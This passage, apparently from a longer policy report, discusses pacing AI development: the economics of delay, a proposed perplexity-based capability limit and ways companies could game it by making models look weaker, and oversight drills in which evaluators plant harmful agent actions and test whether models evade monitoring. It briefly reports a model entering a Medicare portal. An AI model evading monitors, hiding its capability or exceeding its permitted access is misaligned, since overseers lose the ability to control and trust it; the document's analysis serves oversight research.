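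A simple calculation shows what a delay has to achieve. Suppose a technology would bring equal benefits every year until a fixed date, and there is a 10 per cent chance that a catastrophe at the start destroys them all. If the benefits would last 100 years, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers that chance by more than 0.9 percentage points. If they would last 20 years, it has to lower the chance by more than 4.7 points. Under Gan's assumptions about safety research, a year's delay would cut the risk from 10 to about 4 per cent, which is enough in both cases. If safety research achieves nothing, the delay fails in both. (The calculation counts only lost benefits. Counting the lives lost in a catastrophe would favour delay.)

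The value of a slowdown depends largely on what people do with the extra time. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people to any significant extent. Studying them to learn about today's risks would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks an extra year or two would be valuable now because researchers have suitable models to study. If he is right, the best time to slow down is after dangerous behaviour appears but before it can do irreparable damage, and nobody knows how long that period lasts.

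One technology can get far ahead of another. Cars, for example, were in use for decades before seat belts became common. Some people who consider slow progress the greater danger also argue that such gaps can't occur, because advances in one field spill over into others.

### A capability limit based on perplexity

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed tying the pace of AI to safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show adequate safeguards to pass each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

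The proposal sets a ceiling on capability and raises it when steering improves, rather than dividing speed by steering. This avoids the problem of finding common units, but somebody still has to measure both quantities.

For capability, Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the *n* pieces of text that actually come next, then

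loss = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n

perplexity = e^loss

A model that predicts text better has a lower perplexity. One that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives each a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text, so developers should use perplexity to compare their progress.

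Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The reply welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches it to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index of general capability.

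| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Developers also measure loss on different data and in different units, so a loss of 0.90 at one company is not equivalent to 0.90 at another.

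*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, summarises Kaplan's other objections, which are about how companies would react. A developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act in ways people don't intend.

A company could cheat a limit based on perplexity by making its model seem less capable than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give any Z in the test text a probability of zero, so its perplexity would be infinite. More subtly, a company could have its model put a tenth of its probability on nonsense, then filter out the nonsense afterwards. This would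 raise perplexity by 11 per cent (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, nevertheless favour the limit. They think that auditors could catch the crudest tricks and that a shared test would make companies comparable. They worry more that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit held. If a company broke the limit or the limit rose, the company could use all those methods at once and quickly make up the lost progress. The delay would still help if safety researchers used it well, but the sudden jump afterwards would leave less time to respond.

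Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. In a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) reads the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, but if no one checked compliance, the limit would depend on companies' good faith. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) raises the same problem about Amodei's plan and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

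### A matching yardstick for steering

Even a perfect measure of capability would cover only half of the proposal, because passing the first threshold depends on people's ability to monitor models, which has no agreed measure. Sienicki and Sienicki define the *capability-control gap* as AI's capability minus people's capacity to control it, but say that neither quantity has an agreed scale. They add that a widening gap does not prove control is inadequate, because there may still be a safety margin, and that a constant gap may already be unsafe.

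Anthropic has proposed tracking how well people oversee AI agents and whether they can intervene. Kaplan would add tests of whether models can evade monitoring. Drills could combine the two, with outside evaluators planting harmful actions among an agent's ordinary work without telling the staff on duty. The evaluators would record how many of these actions the company caught and how long it took to stop each one. They would repeat the drill with every new model, since existing monitors may not catch its harmful actions.

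The results would be more useful if reported alongside how much the AI is used. Suppose a company's agents run for a million hours a month and take one harmful action every 10,000 hours, or 100 in all. If monitoring catches 95 per cent of them, it misses 5. If the next model takes harmful actions at the same rate but runs for twice as many hours, and monitoring catches only 80 per cent, then monitoring misses 40, eight times as many as before.

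Companies could train their staff and monitors to pass the drills, so evaluators would have to keep changing the drills. They would also miss harms that nobody has imagined. But drills would measure steering capacity before an accident and independently of it, which hardly any of the historical studies did.

Outsiders would need to be able to publish what they find. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Detailed figures on speed may therefore be harder to publish than the results of safety drills. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that progress in monitoring deserves at least as much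 attention as model performance.

### Decisions the measure can inform

Response times can help in judging whether a waiting period is long enough. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. OpenAI took 24 days from the June alert to its first pause, and about 58 days to discover that a model had entered the Medicare portal. A 14-day wait would have ended before either event, while a 60-day wait would have covered both, the second by only about two days. Anthropic may respond faster than OpenAI did, and drills could test this.

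The same comparison works for warning signs. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* suggests treating AI as very dangerous once it could triple a company's pace of software progress, with a doubling as an early warning. If progress accelerated suddenly, there would be little time between the two. A company could estimate that time and check whether it is long enough to put its safeguards in place. If not, the company would need an earlier warning sign.

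The measure is probably most useful for staged releases, because the developer can choose the exposure. Suppose customers would run a new agent for 10 million hours a day at full release, a fault causes one serious incident per 100,000 hours, and the developer needs three days to correct it. If the developer starts with 1 per cent of that use, it can expect about one incident a day, and so about three during the correction. If it releases the agent to everyone at once, it can expect about 300 in the same three days.

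Developers can also use the figures to estimate how long the first stage should last. The chance of seeing at least one incident within three days is 95 per cent (1 − e^(−3)), so six days would usually be enough to notice the fault and correct it. A fault that causes one incident per 10 million hours would have only a 6 per cent chance of appearing in those six days, but would cause about one incident a day after full release. If even one such incident would be unacceptable, the developer cannot rely on a staged release and needs evidence of safety before anyone uses the agent.

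A single score should not determine when to pause AI development. For a 30-day review of Google's models, the ratio could be far below 1 or well above it, depending on which interval counted as the time available. If the law required a pause above 1, companies and regulators would argue about the interval instead of the danger. The score would also leave out the benefits of continuing, and it would not distinguish a harmless technology from a catastrophic one.

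A ratio above 1 on every reasonable definition, as at Knight Capital, is a good reason to hold back expansion until the response improves. A low ratio is much weaker evidence that expansion is safe, because it covers only the harms whose timing somebody thought to measure.
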